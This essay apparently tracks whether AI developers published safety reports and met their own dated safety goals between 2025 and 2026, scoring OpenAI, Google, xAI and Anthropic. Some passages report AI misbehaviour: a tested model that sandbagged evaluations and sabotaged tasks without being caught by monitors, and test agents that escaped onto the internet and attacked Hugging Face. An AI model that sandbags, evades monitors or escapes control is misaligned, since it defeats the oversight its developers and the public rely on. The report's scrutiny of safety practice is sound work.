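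Google made a similar argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It called the March version a "preview" and said that a detailed technical report would follow when the final version became available to everyone. That report came with the general release on June 17, 84 days after the preview. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google published a short model card three weeks after the preview launched. They also note that the public could already use the preview and that Google was making it widely available to American college students.

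The better launch date is the first day people outside the company and its chosen testers can use the model, because the risks begin then, whatever the company calls the version. If the report were due only at general release, a company could postpone it indefinitely by keeping the model in preview.

OpenAI met this stricter standard with GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations, with ChatGPT subscribers to follow within days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the same date as that limited release.

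### Late testing or late publication

A late report can mean that the company released the model before finishing its tests, or that it finished the tests but hadn't written them up. The first is much worse because it exposes the public to risks the company hasn't measured. In the second case, the company may know the risks, but outsiders can't check its judgement before people start relying on the model.

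Google argued that only publication was late. On April 2, 2025, a spokesperson told *Fortune* that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through "pre-release testing", including development tests and separate "assurance evaluations", and that documentation was "forthcoming". When the model card came out two weeks later, Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, was not convinced. The card was six pages long and lacked important results, such as details of attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. In a thread on X, which Kahn and Nolan quote, he wrote that this suggested Google hadn't finished testing before the launch, and perhaps still hadn't. He added that Google might instead have finished but decided to hold back results until all its users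 had the model.

We can't tell from the public evidence which of them was right. By July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute compared companies' reports, Google's card had grown to 17 pages, eight of them on severe risks. Google may have run more tests in the meantime or published more of the tests it had already run. The table therefore lists publication as 22 days late and leaves testing as "unknown". Companies could easily remove this doubt by publishing the date on which each test ended.

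The charge that Google reneged is fair in one respect. Google had promised reports on its major releases, but for three weeks people were using what it called its most capable model without one. Google's reply about testing doesn't address the missing report.

### Models without a report

OpenAI said it did not publish a safety report on GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". Its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released two days later with a full report, beat GPT-4.1 on many tests. Whether this defence holds under the White House commitments depends on what they mean by the "current" frontier. GPT-4.1 was probably exempt if a model has to beat everything available on the day of its release, but clearly covered if it only has to beat the best models of July 2023, when the companies signed. The commitments named GPT-4 as an example of the existing frontier, which favours the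 second reading.

OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than its earlier model GPT-4o, which the company's own tests had placed below the level at which it would be unsafe to release. Kahn and Nolan point out that without a safety report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 was also below that level.

GPT-5.4 Pro is a weaker case. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026 with a system card for its Thinking version, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*. The essay *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means "state of the art") objects that the card didn't cover Pro, which was arguably the most capable model publicly available at the time. It concedes that catastrophic misuse of Pro was highly unlikely.

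OpenAI's Pro versions seem to be the same trained model given more computing power, with software that makes several attempts at an answer and picks the best. For o3-pro, an earlier Pro version, OpenAI said the underlying model was o3 and referred readers to o3's card. Relying on the underlying model's card is reasonable if its tests already allowed for the extra computing power and repeated attempts. If they didn't, these could push Pro past a capability threshold that the Thinking version hadn't reached.

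xAI has less of a defence. The Future of Life Institute found no card for Grok 3 in July 2025, and no safety tests in the post that announced it. xAI published Grok 4's card on August 20, the same day as its overdue safety framework and six weeks after people had started using the model. It had Grok 4.1's card ready on launch day that November.

These judgements affect the overall rate. If reports for Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro were due only at their wider release, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 Pro needed no report of their own, then companies were on time for 20 of 22 releases (91%), and both failures were xAI's.

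### Punctual reports can be thin

The gap in days does not measure what a report contains. The Future of Life Institute counted the pages each company gave to different subjects in spring and summer 2025.

| Model | Gap (days) | Pages in report | Pages on severe risks | Pages on outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 122 | 36 | 2 |
| o3 | 0 | 31.5 | 16 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +22 | 17 | 8 | 0.5 |
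| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 14.5 | 1 | None listed |
| Grok 3 | No report | | | |

Meta published its report on time but gave no figures for its tests on weapons or cyberattacks. Google's report was late but eventually included much more detail, so anyone deciding whether to trust the models would have learned more from it if they could wait.

Length is a crude measure, since a long report can still contain mistakes. OpenAI updated the Astra card on three days in the month after launch. It corrected scores on a medical test that it had run with the wrong settings. It also added that finding no failures in its tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) did not prove that the model would be reliable elsewhere. OpenAI listed each change publicly. Without that list, a reader in October could not have known what the card contained at launch.

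### Has the law made reports more punctual?

California's SB 53 made much of what developers had promised a legal requirement. It applies to developers of the most powerful models and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Fortune (2026). They must publish and follow a framework that covers catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They may not make misleading statements about their compliance.

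The law also requires a developer to publish the launch report no later than the day it deploys a new model. According to TensorFeed, the report must state the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risk, and describe the part that outside evaluators played. If a loss of control or unauthorised access causes injury or damage, the company has 15 days to tell the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can bring a case.

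The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on July 10, 2025. The legal duties behind it took effect for new models on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models by the time they put it on the market, but they don't have to publish the report in full.

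In the table, companies published reports on time for six of the eleven releases between January and July 2025, seven of seven from August to December, and five of six in 2026. The improvement came before SB 53 took effect and began before California's governor had signed it. The timing fits the start of the EU duties better. It also fits a simpler explanation, that journalists embarrassed Google, OpenAI and xAI in the first half of 2025. All three companies had planned further releases and could expect the same reporters to check.

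The numbers are too small to tell which of these explanations is right. Companies may also have prepared for SB 53 before it applied, as xAI did when it replaced its framework a day early. The law's effect would be clearer if a company that usually published late had started publishing on time in January 2026, but by then no company in the table was still publishing late.

### The disputes over OpenAI's compliance

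Both public allegations against OpenAI under SB 53 are about what was missing from reports that came out on time.

The first, in February 2026, was the Midas Project's charge about safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it needed those safeguards only for models able to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability. It relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of completing tasks alone, so OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had the ability.

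OpenAI clarified its framework in the safety report for the model in dispute. If the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have fixed it before the launch. The attorney general's office told Nolan it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In May OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it named as the framework SB 53 requires. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. OpenAI sorts models into tiers one to three by how dangerous their abilities are.

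In its second allegation, in September 2026, the Midas Project said OpenAI had never assigned those tiers to any model. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations, and the maximum fine would be $3 million if each release counts as one violation.

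OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices fit legal requirements. It had rated the recent models under the older framework, and gave Astra the highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical".

OpenAI promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which is weaker than promising to assign one for every risk. It has defined no tiers for harmful manipulation, and it describes most of those for loss of control as exploratory. It also promises to publish "details" of its assessments at launch but doesn't specify that these will include the tiers.

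However, OpenAI writes in the same document that it reviews the tiers for each category of risk before deciding whether a model is acceptable. So either it had tiers for Astra to publish, or it seems to have skipped a step of its own procedure, which SB 53 requires it to follow.

The missing tier matters little for cyberattacks. OpenAI defines its third tier in almost the same words as its "Critical" level, so readers can work out that Astra belongs there. They can't do the same for loss of control because, as the Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework doesn't rate that risk as a separate category.

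According to the Astra card, when testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes completed acts of sabotage unnoticed. Under the May framework, a model reaches the second tier if it matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can "reliably" evade detection across many kinds of test. Readers can't tell from this evidence whether OpenAI thinks Astra qualifies. So the allegation is well founded as a complaint about disclosure, at least for loss of control. Whether the lack of disclosure is a violation depends on how much a court would let OpenAI excuse under the phrase "appropriate and practicable".

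OpenAI updated the Astra card on September 22 and 29, after the allegation, and listed no risk tiers among the changes.

### What California has done since

California is investigating OpenAI, but over a different matter. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. The state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

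Bonta filed the suit on November 16. The front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. The unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case. But the suit is about how OpenAI tested its models and doesn't resolve whether OpenAI had to publish a risk tier on launch day.

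The state also accuses OpenAI of holding back information. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state described OpenAI's reply to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A court has yet to test these allegations.

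Even if the 53 or more undisclosed incidents happened, they don't necessarily show that a deadline was missed. SB 53 requires reports to the state, not the public, and only for incidents that are serious enough. The deadline is also counted from when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A company that monitors its models poorly therefore gets a later deadline, and it has no deadline for an incident it never notices.

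*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. It argues that California still needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The OpenAI disputes support this argument. It took a nonprofit and two reporters to notice that the tiers were missing, and an investigation started only after an attack on another company.

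### Promises of outside testing

In June 2023 the British government said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give it early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November, at the AI summit at Bletchley Park, a larger group of companies agreed that governments should be able to test models before release. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute to do the testing.

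Testing before launch has been patchy since then. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that, of the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to pre-launch access. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2025, Google would not tell Nolan and Kahn whether either institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had given the British institute earlier Gemini models.

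No on-time rate can be calculated here, because the companies never said which models they would hand over or how long before launch. Google's silence is a problem under a different promise, made in Seoul, to explain how outsiders, "if at all", help to assess its models' risks. The half page on outside tests in its card partly meets that promise, but Google doesn't say there whether a government was among the testers.

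OpenAI made a more specific promise about Astra, a model it thought might have reached the "Critical" level. On August 7, 2026, it paused work on the model and committed to outside evaluation (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released*). It released Astra 27 days later. Forkast reports that the British institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, both evaluated it. Gray Swan, which specialises in attacking AI systems, tested whether hidden instructions could hijack it. OpenAI kept its promise, though this doesn't show whether the testers had enough time.

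That commitment went beyond OpenAI's standing policy. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek advice from outside experts. SB 53 requires companies to describe the role of outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any.

Anthropic has promised outside review of some of its Risk Reports, the regular assessments of its models that it publishes under the RSP. The review becomes compulsory only when its models pass a certain level of ability. When Anthropic introduced the rule in February 2026, it said its current models did not yet require a review. It had already tried outside review voluntarily in October 2025, when METR reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. The compulsory reviews have no calendar date, and Anthropic judges whether its models have reached the level that triggers them. Until they do, the promise can't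 count as kept or broken.

In autumn 2026 both companies went further and let outside evaluators work inside their organizations. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but can't veto what they publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

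Anthropic announced the access after granting it, so there was no deadline to meet. The on-time rate should exclude it, just as it excludes a model announced on the day it ships. For OpenAI's four evaluators, the useful date will be when their findings are published. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication, so the record should include both the day each evaluator finished its report and the day the report became public.

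## Checking the dated safety goals companies set themselves

By December 5, 2026, seven deadlines on Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap had passed, and the company had kept five of them. That is 71%, compared with 54% for announced product launches, though three of the five were easy to keep. Few other developers have set dates for their own safety work, but OpenAI has set several. Its results range from parental controls that came three days early to a tool for artists and writers that still didn't exist a year after it was due.

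A company that sets its own goals can choose easy ones and give itself plenty of time, so the difficulty of each goal matters as much as its date.

### The eight goals of February 2026

Anthropic introduced the roadmap in the same RSP rewrite that removed its pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the goals as "ambitious, yet achievable". They aren't binding, but they count as promises here, as planned launches do.

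The outcomes below come mainly from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of finished and changed goals, and from the roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), last updated on October 19.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Target | Outcome by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on storing customers' data | Apr 1, 2026 | Finished Mar 29 |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | Apr 1, 2026 | Two recorded as started on Apr 2 |
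| Publish policy proposals for governments | Jul 1, 2026 | Published Jun 10 |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | Oct 1, 2026 | Partly met, retired Oct 19 |
| Beat outside hackers at finding holes in its safeguards | Jan 1, 2027 | Finished Oct 6, 2026 |
| Investigate misuse automatically | Jan 1, 2027 | Open |
| Keep and analyse central records of its AI development | Jan 1, 2027 | Open |
| Make most of a list of security improvements | Jul 1, 2027 | Open |

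The data report concerned customers whose conversations Anthropic agrees not to store. Such agreements protect confidential material but make misuse harder to detect. After finishing the report, Anthropic had six weeks to publish a new goal based on it or announce that it wouldn't set one. On May 5, five days before the deadline, it announced that it wouldn't, because it had already begun a larger project on data storage and thought its internal processes would keep that project moving.

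Anthropic logged the policy proposals as complete on July 8, a week after the deadline. But the document it counts as meeting the goal, its Advanced AI Framework, was already public by June 10, when Constantin (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The goal was therefore met 21 days early instead of seven days late. When Anthropic announced the framework in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it described the framework as a roadmap for governing increasingly capable systems. That matches the February goal closely enough to suggest that Anthropic didn't pick a convenient document afterwards.

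Whether the proposals were complete is more debatable. The goal was to manage AI risks "globally", but Anthropic (2026) wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government. Anthropic said that many of the principles apply elsewhere and that other governments should adapt them.

The best result on the roadmap is for the goal on red-teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with weapons, and it wanted an internal method that would do at least as well as all of them together. It built an automated system and tested it on eight questions from its bounty programme against three generations of filters, for 24 contests in total. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had run for weeks or months.

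Anthropic had only moderate confidence of finishing this research on time, and it finished 87 days early. The evidence has some gaps, because the goal covered chemical and biological weapons but the comparison Anthropic describes used only its filters for biological ones. Beating the best entry on each question also isn't quite the same as finding more weaknesses than all the entrants combined. Anthropic says it will publish a fuller account.

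### Security projects that changed along the way

Anthropic chose two of the seven candidate security projects on its February list. The first was to find out how its work would function under extreme security, for example on networks cut off from the outside. The second was a way to sign a model's outputs so that Anthropic could check which weights had produced them. This check could reveal whether an attacker had altered the model.

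Anthropic says only that both projects had begun "by April 2nd", so we can't tell whether they had begun by April 1. April 2 is probably the day someone updated the page, because Anthropic also logged the data report that day, although it had finished the report on March 29.

In April Anthropic set a deadline of May 15 for Phase 1 of the extreme-security project, which consists of a list of the components needed and a first estimate of costs and timing. On May 5 it postponed the deadline by 138 days, to September 30. It said it had moved people to its broader security improvements, which it expected to benefit safety more. By that account, the delay came from other safety work rather than from a product. Anthropic added that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

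In October Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had made the list and gone beyond Phase 1 by building prototype environments to measure how much the security would reduce productivity. It had not worked on physical security, which it had described as part of the whole project. It now planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future, so the delayed work may have eased its doubts.

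The missing physical security counts against the project but not clearly against Phase 1, which Anthropic had defined as a list and an estimate. Anthropic missed the May date in any case. It had chosen that date after picking the project and looking at the work, so the date was a better-informed promise than the February roadmap's limit, which gave each project six months to answer its main questions. September 30 was just inside that limit, so one could argue that the delay mattered little.

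The output-signing project kept its original deadline of September 30. Anthropic says that a prototype works on its live systems and that it now signs all internal traffic from its models, which has already exposed one harmless error. In April it promised "provable inference". It now calls the work "inference verification" because strict proof is only one way to get the assurance it wants. The change could be a sensible technical choice or a lower standard, and the public description is too short to tell which.

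Even the target dates need checking against old copies of the page. The May version of Anthropic (2026) gave September 15 as one of the two dates for the security projects, while its list of updates gave September 30. Anthropic corrected the date in July and called it a typo. The archive now shows only September 30 for the May version. A reader relying on the uncorrected page would have counted Phase 1 as 15 days late because of the error.

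### The goal that Anthropic retired

Anthropic failed to complete its goal on Claude's constitution, the document that describes the character and principles it wants its Claude models to have. By October 1 it aimed to do four things:

- keep the public constitution in step with the version it uses in training
- run a systematic check of its training data against the constitution
- assess how its models behave, partly through interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
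- thoroughly challenge its own arguments that the models are safe, probably by testing whether its methods catch models it has deliberately trained to misbehave

Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the deadline, on October 19. It said it had kept the public constitution up to date and that interpretability evidence appears in all its recent system cards. It had also challenged its safety arguments, though less extensively than it intended. The check of training data had found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later run on a sample found nothing either.

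Anthropic promised a systematic process, and a few clean samples are weak evidence about the data it will use for its next model, though stopping a check that finds nothing can be a good use of staff time. The public also can't see the existing reviews that made the check seem redundant. Splitting this goal into its two published halves, one on the constitution and training data and the other on assessments, wouldn't improve Anthropic's rate, because both are incomplete.

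Anthropic had stated high confidence in the parts of the assessments that did not use interpretability and only moderate confidence in those that did. The interpretability work succeeded, but the company fell short in challenging its own arguments, which seems to belong to the part it had been more confident about.

Anthropic had also changed one requirement in July. It had originally promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal update. Now the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the updated text, which can be much later. Anthropic called the change a clarification. The change doesn't affect the score, because the goal was incomplete for other reasons.

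### Three ways to score the roadmap

Seven promises from the roadmap fell due before the record closed. Four date from February, two come from the April plans for the security projects, and one is the decision that followed the data report. The red-teaming goal isn't among them, because its deadline is January 1, 2027.

Under the strict rule, a promise counts as kept only if there is a record of delivery by the first deadline and the result matches the original wording. The middle rule keeps the first deadline but accepts anything that does substantially what Anthropic promised, the same standard applied to products in the launch table. The lenient rule accepts revised deadlines and Anthropic's own verdicts.

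| Promise | First deadline (2026) | Slip (days) | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data report | Apr 1 | −3 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Start security projects | Apr 1 | +1 at most | Missed | Kept | Kept |
| Decide on a follow-up data goal | May 10 | −5 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Extreme-security project, Phase 1 | May 15 | +138 | Missed | Missed | Kept |
| Policy proposals | Jul 1 | −21 | Missed | Kept | Kept |
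| Output-signing prototype | Sep 30 | 0 | Missed | Kept | Kept |
| Claude's constitution | Oct 1 | Not delivered | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| On-time rate | | | 29% | 71% | 86% |

The middle rule counts Anthropic's goal of starting the security projects as met, although this is in doubt. Counting it as missed would lower the success rate from 71% to 57%. The median slip is zero days, close to the launch median of two days early. The success rate for launches is well within the 95% confidence interval for five successes out of seven, which is about 36% to 92%.

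All seven promises named a particular day or a fixed number of weeks. Companies kept only 38% of launch promises with similarly narrow dates, so Anthropic's record looks good by comparison. It looks less good given that three of its promises were to write an internal report, decide whether to set another goal and start a project, which a large company can arrange in a few weeks if it wants to. Anthropic kept two of the other four, or 50%.

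### How much depends on Anthropic's word

Anthropic sets the goals, decides whether it has met them and chooses when to report the results. Its log has no entry between July 29 and October 19, so the constitution goal stayed on the roadmap for 18 days after its deadline with no word on whether it had been met. Readers also waited 19 days to learn what had happened to the two security projects.

Outsiders can confirm that the policy framework exists and that Anthropic announced its decision on data storage. They have only Anthropic's account of the data report, the start of the security projects and the signing prototype. If we treat those three as unknown, the rate under the middle rule is between 29% and 71%.

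The account is somewhat credible because the company admitted doing less testing than it intended and didn't declare the constitution goal "broadly achieved", the phrase it used for the security projects. GovAI considers the roadmap valuable for transparency but notes that it still relies largely on self-reporting.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, takes a harsher view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that the policy leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, and suspects that Anthropic put the roadmap in a separate document because it expected to change it often. The log shows that Anthropic moved one deadline, reworded one requirement and retired one goal in eight months, which partly supports his view. But Anthropic published each change with a reason and archived the earlier wording. None of the launches in the product table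 had a comparable public log.

Anthropic's policy provides two further checks. Each Risk Report must discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals the company missed, so the next one should cover the constitution goal. There is also a yearly outside review, but it covers procedures, not how well Anthropic did the work. Some goals will still be hard to judge because Anthropic withholds parts of the roadmap to avoid helping attackers. For example, outsiders may never be able to confirm that it made the "strong majority" of security improvements due by July 2027.

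### Deadlines in the next few weeks

Anthropic has set itself a goal of publishing a policy proposal on embedded evaluators by December 15, 2026. The goal follows its decision to give outside evaluators deeper access, which it described in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The proposal should explain how governments can support such access, who should pay for it and how evaluators can stay independent.

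*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) already sketches a law with five principles, one of which covers embedded evaluators. Amodei calls the sketch an early outline, so the goal remains open. He also discusses the pace of AI development, the subject of another policy goal, due on January 15, 2027. Anthropic can meet that goal by publishing either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided not to make one.

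The two goals due on January 1 are much harder and will test the roadmap better than any of the paperwork due in spring. The first requires Anthropic to have a system that investigates misuse with little or no human involvement, beginning with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. The second requires central records of all the company's critical AI development, and AI systems that search those records for sabotage, security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

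A company can also meet a goal on schedule but too late for the danger it addresses. Anthropic expects to have met most of the roadmap's goals by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for this kind of automation.

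### Risk Reports every three to six months

Anthropic has met the only deadline that has passed so far for its Risk Reports. It published the first report under its new policy, *Risk Report* (2026), in February, and the second on August 14, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the first came out with the policy on February 24, the second was due by August 24 and came out ten days early. The third is due by February 14, 2027.

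Anthropic must also publish each report within 30 days of its coverage date, the last day for which it covers the company's models. The August report, *Risk Report* (2026), has a coverage date of July 15 and was published exactly 30 days later. Its contents page lists the rule on coverage dates among the parts of the policy that changed after February.

The policy sets another 30-day limit that outsiders can't check as easily. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the August document revealed a model more capable than any Anthropic had released. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination about that model, so the company was on time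 if it did so on or after July 15.

According to The Next Web, the 186-page August report disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its filters for biological weapons, and gave a less reassuring verdict on safety than February's. So keeping to the timetable did bring out facts that embarrassed the company. But the lapse lasted longer than the interval between reports, and a company can't report a failure it hasn't noticed.

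Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report. Readers had no independent view of the August report until November, when METR published its review 83 days after the report came out. This isn't clearly a missed deadline, because it isn't public when METR received its private copy, and the review was part of a larger assessment that used much other confidential data.

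Before this timetable existed, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, five days after releasing the model. Anthropic kept its promise, because it had not said the reports would be public on launch day.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI's best-known safety promise is not due until July 2027, but the team it was meant for no longer exists. In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to study how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the work over that period.

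The team lasted about ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

These are insiders' accounts, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures that would confirm or refute them. OpenAI also had not said how much computing power the team would get each year, so in theory it could provide most of it near the end. It has since acquired so much more that a fifth of its 2023 supply would be a small share of what it has now.

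In August 2024 Altman restated the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. Those efforts could include filtering harmful requests and testing products before launch, which OpenAI would have to do anyway. The original promise was different because it was for long-term research by a particular team. It should stay in the record as undelivered unless OpenAI shows by July 2027 that it gave that research its full share. Because the original promise can't yet be counted in the on-time rate, that rate makes OpenAI look better than the evidence warrants.

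### Media Manager and the child-safety deadlines

In May 2024 OpenAI said it was building Media Manager, a tool that would let artists, writers and other owners of creative work say whether OpenAI could train models on their work. It aimed to have the tool in place "by 2025". TechCrunch reported on January 1, 2025 that the tool had not appeared, and quoted a former employee who could not remember anyone working on it. OpenAI still had not released it by the end of 2025, so it missed the deadline even if "by 2025" meant by the end of that year.

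Media Manager would have protected people's rights over their work and had little to do with severe risks, so someone who defines safety narrowly could leave it out. It also resembles a product more than most safety work does, since OpenAI had to build a tool and release it. Counted as a product, it belongs with Claude 3.5 Opus among the things companies announced and didn't deliver.

OpenAI did much better on a deadline it set under public pressure. In late August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. On September 2 OpenAI promised parental controls within a month. Parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, limit how ChatGPT responded, switch off features such as memory, and receive a warning if the system detected acute distress. OpenAI launched the controls on September 29, three days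 before the deadline.

The parental controls were part of a 120-day plan that ended on December 31. OpenAI named four areas: helping more people in crisis, making it easier to reach emergency services and experts, connecting users with people they trust, and protecting teenagers. Besides the controls, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, widened access to crisis hotlines and appointed a council of experts on well-being. By the end of the year, it had not released a way for adults to name a trusted contact.

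OpenAI had warned that some of the four improvements would take longer than 120 days and promised only to launch "as many of these improvements as possible" that year, so the result was not clearly a miss. Only doing nothing would clearly have broken that promise. The parental controls had a list of features and a one-month limit, and OpenAI delivered them.

OpenAI was less punctual that autumn with a product, ChatGPT's adult mode, which missed its December date. The comparison slightly favours OpenAI's safety work, but the adult mode was late because the company's age checks weren't ready. The lawsuit also gave OpenAI an unusually strong reason to keep the September promise, and it had no such reason with Media Manager.

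### Other developers

When Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024, it aimed to put the framework fully into practice by early 2025. On February 4, 2025, it announced that it had built the framework into its evaluations of models such as Gemini 2.0, which would be 55 days early if "early 2025" runs to the end of March. It published a revised framework the same day. Google's claim is plausible, but outsiders couldn't observe the process, so the entry stays "unknown".

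| Promise | Due by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: computing power for Superalignment | Jul 5, 2027 | Not yet due, team dissolved |
| OpenAI: Media Manager | Dec 31, 2024 | Not released by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI: parental controls | Oct 2, 2025 | Three days early |
| OpenAI: rest of the 120-day plan | Dec 31, 2025 | Partly delivered |
| Google DeepMind: safety framework in full use | Mar 31, 2025 | Early by its own account |
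| xAI: updated safety framework | May 10, 2025 | 102 days late |
| Meta: parental controls for AI characters | Mar 31, 2026 | Unknown |

In October 2025 Meta said that from early 2026 parents would be able to stop teenagers from chatting with its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. The suspension wasn't what Meta had promised, but it protected teenagers more than the parental controls would have, at least for a while.

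Microsoft's safety framework provides for checks at least every six months on whether its most capable models have gained dangerous abilities. Microsoft does the checks internally and doesn't publish a dated log of them, so outsiders can't tell whether it meets the six-month deadline.

Pooling these cases with the roadmap into one rate would mix a complete list with well-known stories, some of which people remember largely because they went wrong.

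DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai appear to have set no calendar deadlines for safety work beyond those in agreements they signed or laws that apply to them, so they can't miss deadlines of their own. A rating that penalized companies for each missed goal and ignored those with no goals would reward companies for not publishing any, and Anthropic's safest response would be to stop publishing its roadmap.

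## Judging promises rewritten before they fall due

A pledge to stop at a capability threshold has no date, so a company can't be late in keeping it. The company can also withdraw the pledge as the threshold gets closer, and a measure of delay would not record the withdrawal. Changes to product promises seldom go unrecorded in this way. When Apple postponed its rebuilt Siri, the original date stayed on record, so the postponement counted as a missed date. Because most safety promises depend on conditions, rewriting them makes the safety record look better than it is unless someone tracks the rewrites separately.

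### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

In its first RSP, published in September 2023, Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the one below. Its models at the time were at ASL-2. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models if it became able to build them faster than it could meet the safety requirements for their level. According to GovAI, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

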